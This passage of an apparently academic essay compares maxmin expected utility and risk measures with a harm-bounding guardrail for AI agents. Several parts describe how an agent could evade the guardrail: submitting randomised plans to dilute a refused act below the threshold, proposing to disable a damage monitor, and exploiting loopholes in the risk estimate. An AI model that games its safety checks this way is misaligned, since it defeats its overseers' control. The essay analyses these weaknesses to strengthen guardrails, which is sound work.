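- The upper collection contains every profile worth more than 1. It is convex because I is superadditive and homogeneous.
- The lower collection contains every profile that is nowhere above the constant 1, every profile that is nowhere above b′, and all mixtures of these. None of them is worth more than 1, because a mixture of b′ with the constant 1 is worth exactly 1.

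The two collections are convex and do not overlap, so a hyperplane (a flat surface) separates them. This hyperplane corresponds to a weighted sum of the utilities in each state. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, P_b. Under P_b, the expected utility of b equals I(b), and the expected utility of every other profile a is at least I(a).

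In the urn with r = q = 0.4, the bet on red rescales to (2.5, 0). The separating line through that point and (1, 1) is 0.4x + 0.6y = 1. Its coefficients are the probabilities of red and black least favourable to the bet. For the bet on black, the line is 0.6x + 0.4y = 1.

Each profile with a positive value supplies one distribution in this way. The credal set C is the smallest closed and convex set containing these distributions. No distribution in C gives a profile an expectation below its value, and the profile's own distribution gives exactly that value, so the value is the minimum expectation over C. For a profile with a value of zero or less, one adds a constant to make the value positive and subtracts it at the end.

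Full independence would make I additive, so that I(a + b) = I(a) + I(b). In the urn, r + q would then equal 1, so the set from r to 1 − q would shrink to a single point and the chooser would maximise expected utility.

Without uncertainty aversion, r + q could be more than 1. A chooser with r = q = 0.6 satisfies the other five axioms, prefers the unknown urn to a known even chance, and values each act by its highest expected utility over the same range from 0.4 to 0.6. The alpha-maxmin rule, which averages the worst and best expected utilities, also satisfies the other five axioms.

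Some of the experimental subjects in the last section do not satisfy uncertainty aversion. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, the median non-neutral subject valued a bet on one of ten colours the same as a known 0.15 chance of winning. Someone who values all ten colours this way violates superadditivity, because their values for the separate bets add up to 1.5, although the bets together yield exactly 1.

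### Hedging and the independence axiom

Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it doesn't account for hedging. Suppose again that between 40% and 60% of the balls in the urn are red, so that a bet on red and a bet on black are each worth 0.4 to a maxmin chooser. Full independence requires the two bets to remain equally valuable when each is mixed with the bet on black by a fair coin toss. But the bet on black mixed with itself is still worth 0.4, while the mixture of red and black is worth 0.5, because the coin toss makes the chance of winning 50% whatever the share of red balls.

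Certainty independence avoids the problem because a constant act cannot hedge anything. Mixing either bet half and half with a known 0.3 chance of winning gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, so the tie remains. The distribution that was worst for the bet is still worst for the mixture. The bets on red and black are anticomonotonic, meaning that one goes up whenever the other goes down. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) is a general study of such pairs, which have the most room for hedging.

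A chooser who cares about hedging may prefer randomising between options to choosing any one of them. Battigalli (2024), in *Notes on Expected Utility and Uncertainty Aversion*, gives an example with an urn of ten lilac and red balls, of which four, five or six are red. One option pays 3 if the ball is red, another pays 3 if it is lilac, and a third pays 1 for certain. Someone who thinks the three compositions equally likely and maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two bets and any mixture of them, since all have an expected payoff of 1.5. For a maxmin chooser, the even mixture is the only best choice. It is worth 1.5, while each bet is worth 1.2 and a mixture with a three-quarters chance of the bet on red is worth 1.35.

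As Battigalli points out, this requires the chooser to commit irrevocably to the random device. If the roulette wheel selects the bet on red, the chooser holds something worth 1.2 and would like to go back to the mixture worth 1.5. An expected utility maximiser never has this problem, because they only randomise between options they find equally good.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's account of the mixture also depends on the order of events. In Anscombe and Aumann's setting, the draw from the urn comes before the coin toss. Whatever the colour of the ball, the coin then gives an even chance of winning, so by monotonicity the mixture is as good as a known even chance. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) accept this reasoning if the draw comes first, but dispute that such mixtures are in general free of ambiguity. If the coin toss comes first, it leaves the chooser with a bet on red or a bet on black, each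 worth 0.4. Someone who applied monotonicity to the two sides of the coin, instead of the two colours, would value the mixture at 0.4.

If the coin is independent of the urn, then before either event the chance of winning is one half under every distribution in the set. A defender can point this out in reply, but it only justifies choosing the mixture in advance.

### Mixing without a coin

Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, derive the same rule without the coin, in a setting like Savage's, where acts yield sums of money and no odds are given in advance. Without lotteries, they need another way to define when one act lies halfway between two others.

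They use a series of prizes equally spaced in utility, which they call a standard sequence. To build one, they choose an event A and observe how a person trades off money if A happens against money if it does not. Suppose the person is indifferent between the two acts in each row.

| One act | An equally good act |
| --- | --- |
| €2 if A happens, €10 otherwise | €1 if A happens, €12 otherwise |
| €2 if A happens, €12 otherwise | €1 if A happens, €15 otherwise |

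In the first row, the rise from €10 to €12 makes up for losing €1 if A happens. In the second, the rise from €12 to €15 makes up for the same loss. The two rises therefore add the same utility, so the utility of €12 is halfway between those of €10 and €15.

Suppose one bet pays €15 on red and €10 on black, and another pays €10 on red and €15 on black. Their half-and-half mixture pays €12 whatever the colour. If a person is indifferent between the two bets, uncertainty aversion requires them to like a certain €12 at least as much as either bet. The mixture involves no coin toss, so the order of events does not matter and the person has no result to regret.

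Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues need seven axioms. Weak order, continuity, monotonicity and uncertainty aversion play much the same role as in the earlier theorem. Constant-independence replaces certainty independence, using ladders instead of lotteries. A structural axiom requires that more money is always better and that a suitable event A exists. The last axiom requires the chooser to treat bets on A according to expected utility when the smaller prize comes with A. Without this requirement, the rungs would not be evenly spaced. Together the axioms are equivalent to maxmin expected utility, again with a unique credal set.

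This version answers the objections about coin tosses when outcomes can be divided, as sums of money can. It is less useful for the guardrail, where harm is a yes-or-no event and a coin toss is therefore the only way to hedge between two acts that the guardrail refuses.

Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues also defend uncertainty aversion against weaker definitions, which only compare ambiguous acts with unambiguous ones. They argue that an ambiguity-averse person worries that the true probabilities are unfavourable to whichever act they choose. Probabilities that are unfavourable to one act may favour another, so combining the two limits the damage, even if some ambiguity remains. The authors call this idea quite reasonable but do not claim that rationality requires it. In 2000, they did not know of a workable formula for people who satisfy all the other axioms but not uncertainty aversion.

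### Probabilities that do not add up

Schmeidler (1989) instead represents ambiguity with a single measure of belief that need not obey the addition rule. This measure, called a capacity, gives each event a number v between 0 and 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less than any event it contains. For the unknown urn, a person might have v(red) = v(black) = 0.4, although v(red or black) is 1. The two values add up to 0.8, and the 0.2 shortfall reflects how little the person knows about the urn.

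Choquet expected utility is the rule for averaging with a capacity. Start with the worst utility the act can yield. Then go up through the better outcomes in order, and multiply each increase in utility by the capacity of the event that the act yields at least that much. If the best, middle and worst utilities are u₁, u₂ and u₃, and they occur on events E₁, E₂ and E₃, the value is

u₃ + (u₂ − u₃) · v(E₁ or E₂) + (u₁ − u₂) · v(E₁).

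An act that yields a utility of 10 on red and 4 on black is worth 4 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.4. If the capacity adds up like a probability, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Schmeidler derives the rule by requiring independence only for comonotonic acts. Two acts are comonotonic if no state gives a better outcome than another state under one act and a worse outcome under the other, so they cannot hedge each other. A constant act is comonotonic with every act, so Schmeidler's axiom implies certainty independence. In 1987, Gilboa derived the same kind of rule in Savage's setting by weakening the sure-thing principle.

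Schmeidler's rule and the maxmin rule agree when the capacity is convex, which means that

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B. The Choquet value is then the lowest expected utility over the core of v, the set of all probability distributions that give every event at least its capacity. For the unknown urn, the core contains every distribution that gives each colour at least 0.4, and the worst of them gives 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 again. Among people who follow Schmeidler's rule, those with a convex capacity are exactly the ones who satisfy the uncertainty aversion axiom.

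Many credal sets are not the core of any capacity. Suppose an urn holds red, yellow and black balls, and all anyone knows is that there are at least twice as many yellow balls as red ones. A bet pays 1 on yellow, loses 2 on red and pays nothing on black. Its expected payoff is never negative, and it is 0 if every ball is black, so a maxmin chooser whose utility equals the payoff values the bet at 0. The result changes if we replace the set with the capacity that assigns each event its lowest probability. The probability of red is at most 1/3, so the lowest probability of yellow or black is 2/3, while the lowest probability of yellow alone is 0. The bet's Choquet value is therefore −2 + 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 0 = −2/3. The capacity contains only a lower limit for each event, so it loses the constraint that yellow is at least twice as likely as red. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem allows any closed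 and convex set of probabilities, so a maxmin model can include this constraint.

Capacities also show that uncertainty aversion is only loosely connected to Ellsberg's choices. In *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, Epstein (1999) uses the three-colour problem, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and a bet on blue-or-green to a bet on red-or-blue. Epstein gives two capacities, shown here in twenty-fourths.

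| Event | Known probability | First capacity | Second capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 8/24 | 8/24 | 2/24 |
| Blue | Unknown | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| Green | Unknown | 7/24 | 4/24 |
| Red or blue | Unknown | 12/24 | 12/24 |
| Red or green | Unknown | 12/24 | 12/24 |
| Blue or green | 16/24 | 13/24 | 8/24 |

A person with the first capacity makes Ellsberg's choices but violates the uncertainty aversion axiom, because the capacity is not convex. Its values for blue and green add up to 14/24, but its value for "blue or green" is only 13/24. So people can prefer known odds in Ellsberg's problem without being maxmin choosers.

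The second capacity is convex, so a person who has it satisfies the axiom and follows the maxmin rule. Yet this person prefers blue to red, and red or blue to blue or green, the opposite of Ellsberg's choices. This happens because the core includes distributions in which red has a probability as low as 2/24, although the person has been told that it is 8/24. The six axioms don't require a chooser to use this information. Epstein criticizes the wide use of Schmeidler's definition outside the lottery setting, not the definition itself.

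### What the set stands for and how large it is

Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two readings of the credal set. On the more direct one, it is a belief, and it extends the Bayesian approach from one prior to several. On the other, it is the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, one of which generates the data. Their axioms then lead to the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, who recommended the procedure with the smallest worst-case loss. In 1950, Wald called this a reasonable solution when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. (Minimax regret, which Savage suggested, is a different rule.)

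Battigalli adds a reading in which the chooser has a probability for each possible distribution but considers only which distributions have a probability above zero. In his urn, one person might think four, five and six red balls equally likely, while another is 98 per cent sure of five. If the second still gives some weight to four and to six, both make the same maxmin choices. Ruling out five would not change those choices, because the worst case is always at one end of the range. Preferences therefore cannot reveal the weights, or whether the chooser has any. The guardrail similarly ignores its posterior weights once it has chosen the plausible set.

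A formula like the minimum over a set suggests a story about what goes on in the chooser's mind, but Nehring (2016) points out that no formal argument can establish anything beyond behaviour from behaviour alone. The proof illustrates this by building the set from the values a person places on acts, whether or not that person has ever thought about rival models.

The axioms also leave the size of the set open. All six are satisfied by a person who is certain that exactly half the balls are red, one who considers every proportion possible, and one who insists without any evidence that between 90% and 95% are red. If someone's preferences are already settled, one can use the theorem to measure their credal set by asking which known chance of winning they consider as good as each bet and working out the set from the answers.

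The designers of a guardrail have no such preferences to measure, and must choose the plausibility cutoff κ before the system can rank any acts. In the running example, a maxmin chooser satisfies all six axioms whether or not the set includes h₃, so the axioms do not determine whether it should.

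## Is a cap on worst-case harm the same thing as maxmin expected utility?

Since the axioms don't specify the credal set, designers can use the plausible set as the credal set. Ranking acts by their harm bound is then exactly maxmin expected utility. A guardrail instead refuses acts whose harm bound is above a threshold and lets an agent pursue reward among the rest. This rule breaks three of Gilboa and Schmeidler's six axioms.

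### Where the two rules match

Give harm a utility of −1 and every other outcome a utility of 0. The expected utility of an act f under a hypothesis h is then −P_h(harm), so

lowest expected utility of f = −(highest P_h(harm) in the plausible set) = −(harm bound of f).

The act with the lowest harm bound is therefore the one a maxmin chooser picks.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's credal set is convex, whereas the plausible set is a finite list, but this difference does not affect the harm bounds. In the running example at κ = 0.1, the list contains h₁ and h₂, with harm probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. Mixing them with weights t and 1 − t gives a harm probability of 0.01t + 0.04(1 − t), which is never above 0.04. In general, a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so adding every mixture of the listed hypotheses leaves every harm bound unchanged. The enlarged set, which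 is the convex hull of the list, is closed and convex.

The match also requires the same set of hypotheses for every act. The simpler rule that Bengio and colleagues prove for independent data doesn't meet this requirement, because for each act it picks the single hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. Suppose h₁ and h₂ have weights of 0.70 and 0.25, and an act has a harm probability of 0.10 under h₁, 0.30 under h₂ and 0 under h₃. The products for h₁ and h₂ are 0.070 and 0.075, so the rule picks h₂ and the bound is 0.30. If the act becomes more dangerous because its harm probability under h₁ rises to 0.12, the products become 0.084 and 0.075, so the rule picks h₁ and the bound falls to 0.12. With a threshold of 0.15, the guardrail refuses the safer act and accepts the more dangerous one, which no maxmin rule can do.

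### What the cap changes

In Bengio and colleagues' simulation, the guardrail forbids some acts and the agent chooses among the rest, favouring those with higher expected reward under the posterior. If the guardrail forbids every act, the episode ends. To compare this procedure with the axioms, we can simplify it into a ranking, which we will call the capped rule. An act is acceptable if its harm bound is at most c. Acceptable acts are ranked by expected reward, and all unacceptable acts tie for last place because the agent cannot do them.

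The counterexamples below are new and do not come from the literature, but they need only arithmetic. They use c = 0.05.

To see certainty independence fail, mix two acts with doing nothing, a constant act that brings no harm and no reward.

| Act | Harm bound | Average reward | Guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f | 0.08 | 10 | Refuses |
| g | 0 | 1 | Accepts |
| Half f, half nothing | 0.04 | 5 | Accepts |
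| Half g, half nothing | 0 | 0.5 | Accepts |

The capped rule prefers g to f, but it prefers the diluted f to the diluted g. A chooser who gives harm a fixed weight relative to reward would never switch like this. Suppose one harm offsets k units of reward. Then f is worth 10 − 0.08k and g is worth 1, so f is better when k is below 112.5. After the dilution, f is worth 5 − 0.04k and g is worth 0.5, so the threshold is still 112.5. The capped rule chooses as if k were above 112.5 in the first choice and below it in the second.

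This failure doesn't depend on ambiguity, since it also occurs if every hypothesis gives f a harm probability of 0.08. An agent that can submit randomised plans could exploit this failure to get around the guardrail, by proposing to do f with probability 0.625 and otherwise do nothing. The plan has a harm bound of exactly 0.05 and an average reward of 6.25, so the agent would never choose g. A guardrail can block this by checking again after the agent has randomised.

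Continuity fails at the threshold. Suppose f now has a harm bound of exactly 0.05 and a reward of 10, so the guardrail just accepts it, while g is harmless and has a reward of 1. A third act, k, has a harm bound of 0.5, and the same hypothesis sets the bounds for f and k. The capped rule ranks f above g and g above k. Continuity requires that f mixed with a small enough chance of k still rank above g. But even a one-in-a-million chance of k raises the harm bound to 0.05000045, so the guardrail refuses the mixture.

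Refusing acts exactly at the threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose the guardrail does this, k has a harm bound of 0.05 and a reward of 20, and f is harmless with a reward of 10. The ranking is again f, g, k. Any mixture of f and k, however little of f it contains, has a harm bound below 0.05 and a reward of at least 10, so it beats g. This violates continuity, which requires some mixture to be worse than g.

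The capped rule also violates monotonicity, which is more surprising because hardly anyone disputes that axiom. Suppose every hypothesis gives a storm a probability of 0.05. In a storm, two acts f and g do the same thing and cause harm with probability 0.5. In calm weather, f has a 0.05 chance of harm and a reward of 10, while g has no chance of harm and a reward of 1. The capped rule prefers f if the weather is sure to be calm and is indifferent if a storm is certain, so by monotonicity f should be at least as good overall. However, the total chance of harm is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0725 for f and 0.025 for g, so the guardrail refuses f and accepts g.

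That verdict is reasonable if we treat c as a budget shared across states. The storm uses up half the budget under either act, and f then exceeds what remains in calm weather. But monotonicity requires a rule to judge an act one state at a time, and a rule with a shared budget cannot do that.

The capped rule also satisfies uncertainty aversion, the axiom that makes a maxmin chooser cautious. The harm bound of a mixture of f and g is never higher than the same weighted average of their harm bounds, so if both are acceptable, their mixture is too. If they also tie on reward, the mixture has the same reward. If the guardrail rejects both, the mixture ranks at least as high as they do, because rejected options share the lowest rank.

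### The coin toss

A mixture of two refused acts can rank strictly higher than both, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Suppose that c = 0.15, that f has a harm probability of 0.2 under h₁ and 0 under h₂, and that g has a harm probability of 0 under h₁ and 0.2 under h₂. The guardrail refuses both acts but accepts a fair coin toss between them, because the toss has a harm probability of 0.1 under each hypothesis.

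The coin does not have to be fair. If it selects f with probability t, the harm probabilities are 0.2t and 0.2(1 − t), and both stay within the threshold for any t from 0.25 to 0.75. (Howard Raiffa turned coin tosses like this into an argument against ambiguity aversion.)

A maxmin chooser with the harm utilities above also prefers the toss to f or g. But if it can also do nothing, it does nothing, because a harm bound of 0 is lower than 0.1. An agent under the capped rule tosses the coin whenever the toss has the higher average reward.

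Unlike diluting f with doing nothing, this hedge needs at least two hypotheses. Under a single hypothesis, the harm probability of a mixture lies between those of the two acts, so mixing two acts that are both above c cannot bring them below it. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, report a theorem by Weber about rules that judge a financial gamble only by its probability distribution under one model. If randomising between two acceptable gambles always gives an acceptable one, and randomising between two unacceptable gambles always gives an unacceptable one, then under some technical conditions the rule must be a cap on expected loss, for some way of measuring loss. A cap on the probability of harm is a special case, in which harm counts as a loss of 1. The theorem is a good justification for the cap when there is one model, but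 when there are several, the coin toss violates the condition on unacceptable gambles.

How much randomising helps depends on the decision rule, according to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), which studies a planner choosing between two actions without knowing which is better. A planner treating a whole population can give each action to a fraction of the people instead of tossing a coin. An AI system handling many similar cases could likewise do f in half of them and g in the other half. On average it would harm one case in ten under either hypothesis, whereas doing f throughout would harm one in five if h₁ is true. A guardrail that checks each case separately would block the system from acting in any of them.

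### Worst case for harm, average for reward

The capped rule judges harm by the worst plausible hypothesis and reward by the posterior average. It treats them differently partly because the designers want a guarantee about harm, while a mistaken estimate of reward only reduces the reward obtained. The other reason is practical: if other people built the agent, the guardrail's designers have no control over how it estimates reward.

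The combination is hard to justify as a preference, even without a cap. Suppose designers replace the cap with a price, and value each act at

average reward − 100 × harm bound.

This rule satisfies continuity, uncertainty aversion and certainty independence, the last because mixing with a constant act changes both terms in proportion. But it violates monotonicity. Consider an event with a probability of 0.01 under h₁, 0.04 under h₂ and 0 under h₃, using the weights of the running example and κ = 0.1. One act loses 100 units of reward if the event happens, and another causes harm if it happens. If the harm is weighted as equal to 100 units of lost reward, the two acts are equally bad in every state. But the rule assigns −1.7 to the lost reward, using the average probability of 0.017, and −4 to the harm, using the highest probability of 0.04.

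A designer can restore monotonicity by subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward in each state and then taking the worst case of the total. The resulting rule is maxmin expected utility. Unlike the capped rule, it also makes the agent pessimistic about reward.

When an agent treats harm more cautiously than reward, its choices can depend heavily on which outcomes count as harm. If a drug might kill a patient, the death counts as harm, and the agent uses the probability given by the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis. If withholding the drug might let the patient die, a guardrail that counts only the harm an act causes treats saving the patient as a reward, and the agent averages over hypotheses. Designers could count deaths from inaction as harm too, but then doing nothing may also exceed the threshold, and the guardrail could refuse every option. LawZero's 2026 guardrail deals with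 this problem by comparing the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it stays silent.

Reward-seeking also affects which of the acceptable acts the agent picks. In the simulation by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chooses among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds. A machine explodes if its payout exceeds a set level, which ends the episode and counts as harm. The machines with the highest average payouts are therefore also the most dangerous, and the agent favours them. Bengio and colleagues chose this rule to mimic cases where a user's profits conflict with safety.

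Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes at each threshold. With c = 0.1, explosions were common even under a guardrail given the true hypothesis, since a 0.1 chance of an explosion in every round adds up to a chance of about 0.93 over 25 rounds. A guardrail with a plausibility cutoff κ close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When κ was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything.

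In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues let the agent pick machines at random and compared the harm bound with the true probability of harm. With a large κ, the bound usually underestimated the danger of machines whose true chance of exploding was one half, and the overestimates came from safer machines. This error is worse when the agent seeks reward instead of picking at random, because it then tends to pick the machines whose danger the bound underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to make sure the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

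### Relatives in finance and engineering

Banks had to solve a similar problem when they decided how much capital to hold against possible losses. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for a measure of risk and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. If the measure is the capital that makes a position acceptable, the properties are as follows:

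- A position that pays at least as much in every scenario needs no more capital.
- Adding a certain €1 to a position reduces the capital it needs by €1.
- Two positions held together need no more capital than they need separately.
- Doubling a position doubles the capital it needs.

Föllmer and Weber explain that, under some technical conditions, every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. If harm counts as a loss of 1, that highest expected loss is the harm bound. The harm bound is thus a coherent risk measure, and the axioms for such measures closely resemble Gilboa and Schmeidler's. For a harm that costs €1 million and a harm bound of 0.04, the bank would need €40,000. However, a coherent measure puts gains and losses on one scale, so a guaranteed gain can offset a risk. Under the capped rule, no reward can offset a harm bound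 above c.

The cap is closer to Value at Risk, which Föllmer and Weber call the industry standard. Under Value at Risk, a position passes if its probability of a loss is at most a set level. The guardrail applies the same test under every plausible hypothesis. After the financial crisis, banking regulators made a limited move in this direction by adding a "stressed" Value at Risk, calculated with models of periods of severe financial stress.

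Value at Risk is not coherent. Suppose two positions each lose money with probability 0.04, in different scenarios. Each passes a Value at Risk test at the 0.05 level, but together they lose money with probability 0.08 and fail. Föllmer and Weber also object that Value at Risk does not measure how large the unlikely losses are. A yes-or-no definition of harm has the same weakness. Unless designers set separate thresholds, an injury to one person and a disaster that kills thousands count against the same allowance.

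Expected shortfall (also called Average Value at Risk) is a coherent alternative that averages the losses in the worst part of the distribution. At a level of 0.05, it equals the highest expected loss over all distributions that make no event more than 20 times as likely as the original model does. A harm with a probability of 0.01 is then treated as if its probability were 0.2, and any harm with a probability above 0.05 is treated as certain.

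With expected shortfall under a single model, choosing between two acts by coin toss is never better than taking the better act. This follows because, as *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2021) shows, the measure is concave in the probabilities. The set of distributions includes some in which the coin is biased towards the worse act, so the toss offers no protection. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) finds that a randomised policy can be strictly better than any deterministic one under coherent measures in general, but that deterministic rules are enough for a version of expected shortfall. The designer therefore chooses whether the worst case extends to the coin, and the harm bound assumes that it does not.

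Fadina and colleagues also give axioms that suit a guardrail better than Gilboa and Schmeidler's in one respect. An analyst supplies the set of models along with the loss, so the set doesn't have to be derived from preferences. Two of their properties together imply a worst-case evaluation, in which the assessed risk equals the highest risk under any single model in the set. The first is that adding models to the set never lowers the assessed risk, so it must be at least as high as under each model alone. The second is that the assessed risk never exceeds the highest one under any single model.

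Fadina and colleagues have doubts about requiring that adding models never lower the risk assessment. If a new model shows a loss to be safe, a risk manager may reasonably want to lower the assessment. But if a hypothesis that gives an act no chance of harm joins the plausible set, the act's harm bound does not change.

The closest relative in machine learning is distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses a model's parameters to minimise the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, often ones close to the observed data. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, identify this with maxmin expected utility, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms apply to it too. They also cover versions that penalise less plausible distributions instead of excluding them. These correspond to a weaker form of certainty independence, which allows the ranking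 to depend on the proportion of the constant act in the mixture but not on which constant act it is. The capped rule violates even this weaker form. If f and g from the table are mixed with an act that has a known 0.05 chance of harm and no reward, instead of with doing nothing, the mixture containing f has a harm bound of 0.065. The guardrail blocks that mixture, so the ranking again favours g.

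The safety-first rule, which the economist A. D. Roy proposed for investors in 1952, is older than all of these. Roy's investor wants to avoid a disastrous return of d or less, but knows only the mean m and standard deviation σ of each portfolio's return. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of disaster is at most σ²/(m − d)² whenever m is above d, whatever the shape of the distribution. Roy recommended the portfolio with the lowest such limit. If d is 0, a portfolio with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 has a limit of 0.25, and one with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 has a limit of 0.11, so the investor should take the second. In effect, Roy ranked portfolios by a harm bound whose set contains every distribution with the given mean and standard deviation. He defended the rule by appealing to the importance of avoiding disaster and did not derive it from axioms.

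(The similarly named rule of Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, does have axioms, but it measures how far an act stays above the worst available option in each state. Adding a bad option can therefore change the ranking of the others, which never happens under the capped rule.)

In 1955 Lester Telser replaced Roy's minimum with a cap. His investor seeks the highest expected return among portfolios whose chance of disaster is below a set level. Operations researchers call a requirement of this kind a chance constraint, and a robust chance constraint if it must hold under every distribution in a set. The capped rule is a problem of this form:

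maximise average reward, subject to P_h(harm) ≤ c for every h in the plausible set.

Engineers generally take the constraint as given rather than deriving it from preferences. A dam designer who plans for all but a one-in-a-thousand flood usually gets that number from a regulator, who has weighed the cost of a higher dam against the damage from a flood. Whoever sets the acceptable-harm threshold c needs to justify it with a similar argument, because maxmin expected utility does not include such a threshold.

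## Why should the most pessimistic model decide when the models disagree?

Designers of a guardrail have to justify both the threshold c and the rule that, when plausible hypotheses disagree, the hypothesis that gives the highest probability of harm should determine whether an act goes ahead. Some arguments for this rule concern what designers can promise about the true hypothesis, and others concern what a careful chooser can defend to other people.

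### A promise about the true hypothesis

If the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, the harm bound, which is the maximum probability of harm across the set, cannot be lower than the true probability. This follows without any axioms about preferences. Designers who know only that the truth is somewhere in the set need the maximum, because any lower number would be too low if the most pessimistic hypothesis were true.

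The posterior average gives a weaker guarantee than the harm bound, which holds whichever hypothesis in the set is true. If the prior accurately reflects how often each hypothesis turns out to be true, acts with an average probability of harm of 0.05 will cause harm about 5 per cent of the time over many such situations.

Proposition 4.5 requires the true hypothesis to stay in the set as data arrive. To explain why it does, Bengio and colleagues treat 1 divided by its posterior weight as if it were a share price. They prove that this price does not rise on average. It therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, since otherwise an investor could profit on average by buying a share and waiting to sell at that level. This means the true hypothesis has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior weight, so a low enough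 cutoff is likely to keep it in the set.

The argument fails if the true hypothesis has no prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The posterior swings between them forever. Suppose the two hypotheses put the chance of heads at 0.6 and 0.4, an act does harm if the coin lands heads, and the cutoff κ is 0.05. Whenever tails are ahead by eight or more, the plausible set contains only the hypothesis biased towards tails, so the harm bound is 0.4 although the true probability of harm is 0.5. A lower cutoff does not prevent this, because tails will eventually build a large enough lead.

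The promise is most useful when data cannot settle a disagreement. Suppose that under a "damage" hypothesis, harm means that damage occurs, while under a "record" hypothesis, it means that a monitor records damage. As long as the monitor works, both hypotheses predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Suppose the record hypothesis has a weight of 0.9 and the damage hypothesis 0.1. An agent then proposes to disable the monitor. The probability that this act causes harm is 0 under the record hypothesis and 0.4 under the damage hypothesis. The posterior average is 0.04, so a guardrail that compares the average with a threshold of c = 0.05 accepts the act, however much data it has seen. The harm bound is 0.4 for any κ up to 0.1, so a guardrail that compares the bound with the same threshold rejects the act.

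However, this protects only against the monitor's first failure. After that, the data fit the record hypothesis better, and the damage hypothesis may lose most of its weight.

### The promise in the slot-machine test

A guardrail that gave every act a harm bound of 1 would also meet the guarantee, but it would reject all of them. Bengio and colleagues' slot-machine simulation gives some idea of how much usefulness a guardrail loses by meeting the guarantee.

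Each of the ten machines has a random selection from ten possible features. A hidden key specifies which features pay, and a machine's average payout is the number of paying features it has. Individual payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible keys. A machine explodes if its payout exceeds about 4.1, the average expected from the best machine.

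Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails.

| What the guardrail compares with c | Explosions and reward |
| --- | --- |
| Harm probability under the true key | Almost no explosions when c is small, but many at c = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | No explosions when c is small; frequent explosions when c is larger, generally with less reward than under the true key |
| Harm bound | Few explosions and little reward when κ is near 0; frequent explosions when κ is near 1 |
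| Harm probability of the key with the largest product of weight and harm probability | About as cautious as the harm bound with a low κ |

Raising κ at first increased both the agent's reward and the number of explosions. At c = 0.1, reward began to fall once κ was high, because so many episodes ended early.

The true key has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee at the 95 per cent level requires κ to be below 0.00005, and even the weakest guarantee requires κ to be below 1/1,024. Bengio and colleagues do not report what this means for the first round, but it can be worked out from the set-up. All the keys then have equal weight, so the plausible set contains as many of them as 1/κ allows. Any cutoff low enough for a guarantee includes all 1,024, including the key under which every feature pays. Under that key, a machine with three features has a 0.13 chance of exploding, and the chance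 is higher for machines with more features. With c = 0.1, the guardrail therefore accepts only machines with two features or fewer. About 57 per cent of episodes have no such machine and end before the agent plays.

With κ = 0.1, the set holds only ten keys in the first round, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which ten. The theorem guarantees nothing at this cutoff. The harm bound covered the true probability much more often than the theorem guarantees at larger cutoffs, though mostly for the safer machines. So in this test, the guarantee is a good argument only for a guardrail that refuses almost everything. At more useful cutoffs, the harm bound had no clear advantage over averaging.

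### Wald's statistician

Wald's minimax rule, which picks the procedure with the smallest worst-case loss, suits people who have no prior for calculating an average loss. Suppose a statistician must choose between two tests for whether a drug is toxic. Test A is wrong 10 per cent of the time, whether the drug is toxic or safe. Test B is wrong 2 per cent of the time for safe drugs and 25 per cent of the time for toxic ones. Test B makes fewer mistakes overall if less than about 35 per cent of drugs are toxic. A statistician who has no idea what that share is cannot calculate test B's overall error rate, but can guarantee an error rate of 10 per cent by choosing test A.

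Wald's reasoning is similar to the guarantee, since both involve a limit that holds whatever the truth is. But the remark by Wald that Gilboa and Schmeidler quote is about cases where no prior is known. The guardrail has a prior, which it uses to select the plausible hypotheses. If that prior is good enough to exclude some hypotheses, it may seem good enough to average over the rest.

One reason is that averaging requires a more accurate prior. Proposition 4.5 requires only that the prior weight of the true hypothesis is not too low, whereas an average depends on all the weights. Suppose the designers gave h₃ in the running example only a tenth of the prior weight it should have had relative to the others. The posterior average is then 0.042, when the correct prior would have given 0.18, so a guardrail that applies the threshold c = 0.05 to the average wrongly accepts the act. With κ = 0.04,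 the harm bound is 0.50 under either prior. But if the designers had given h₃ only a hundredth of the weight it should have had, it would have dropped out of the plausible set, and the harm bound would have been 0.04. Taking the maximum therefore protects against moderate errors in the prior but not against large ones.

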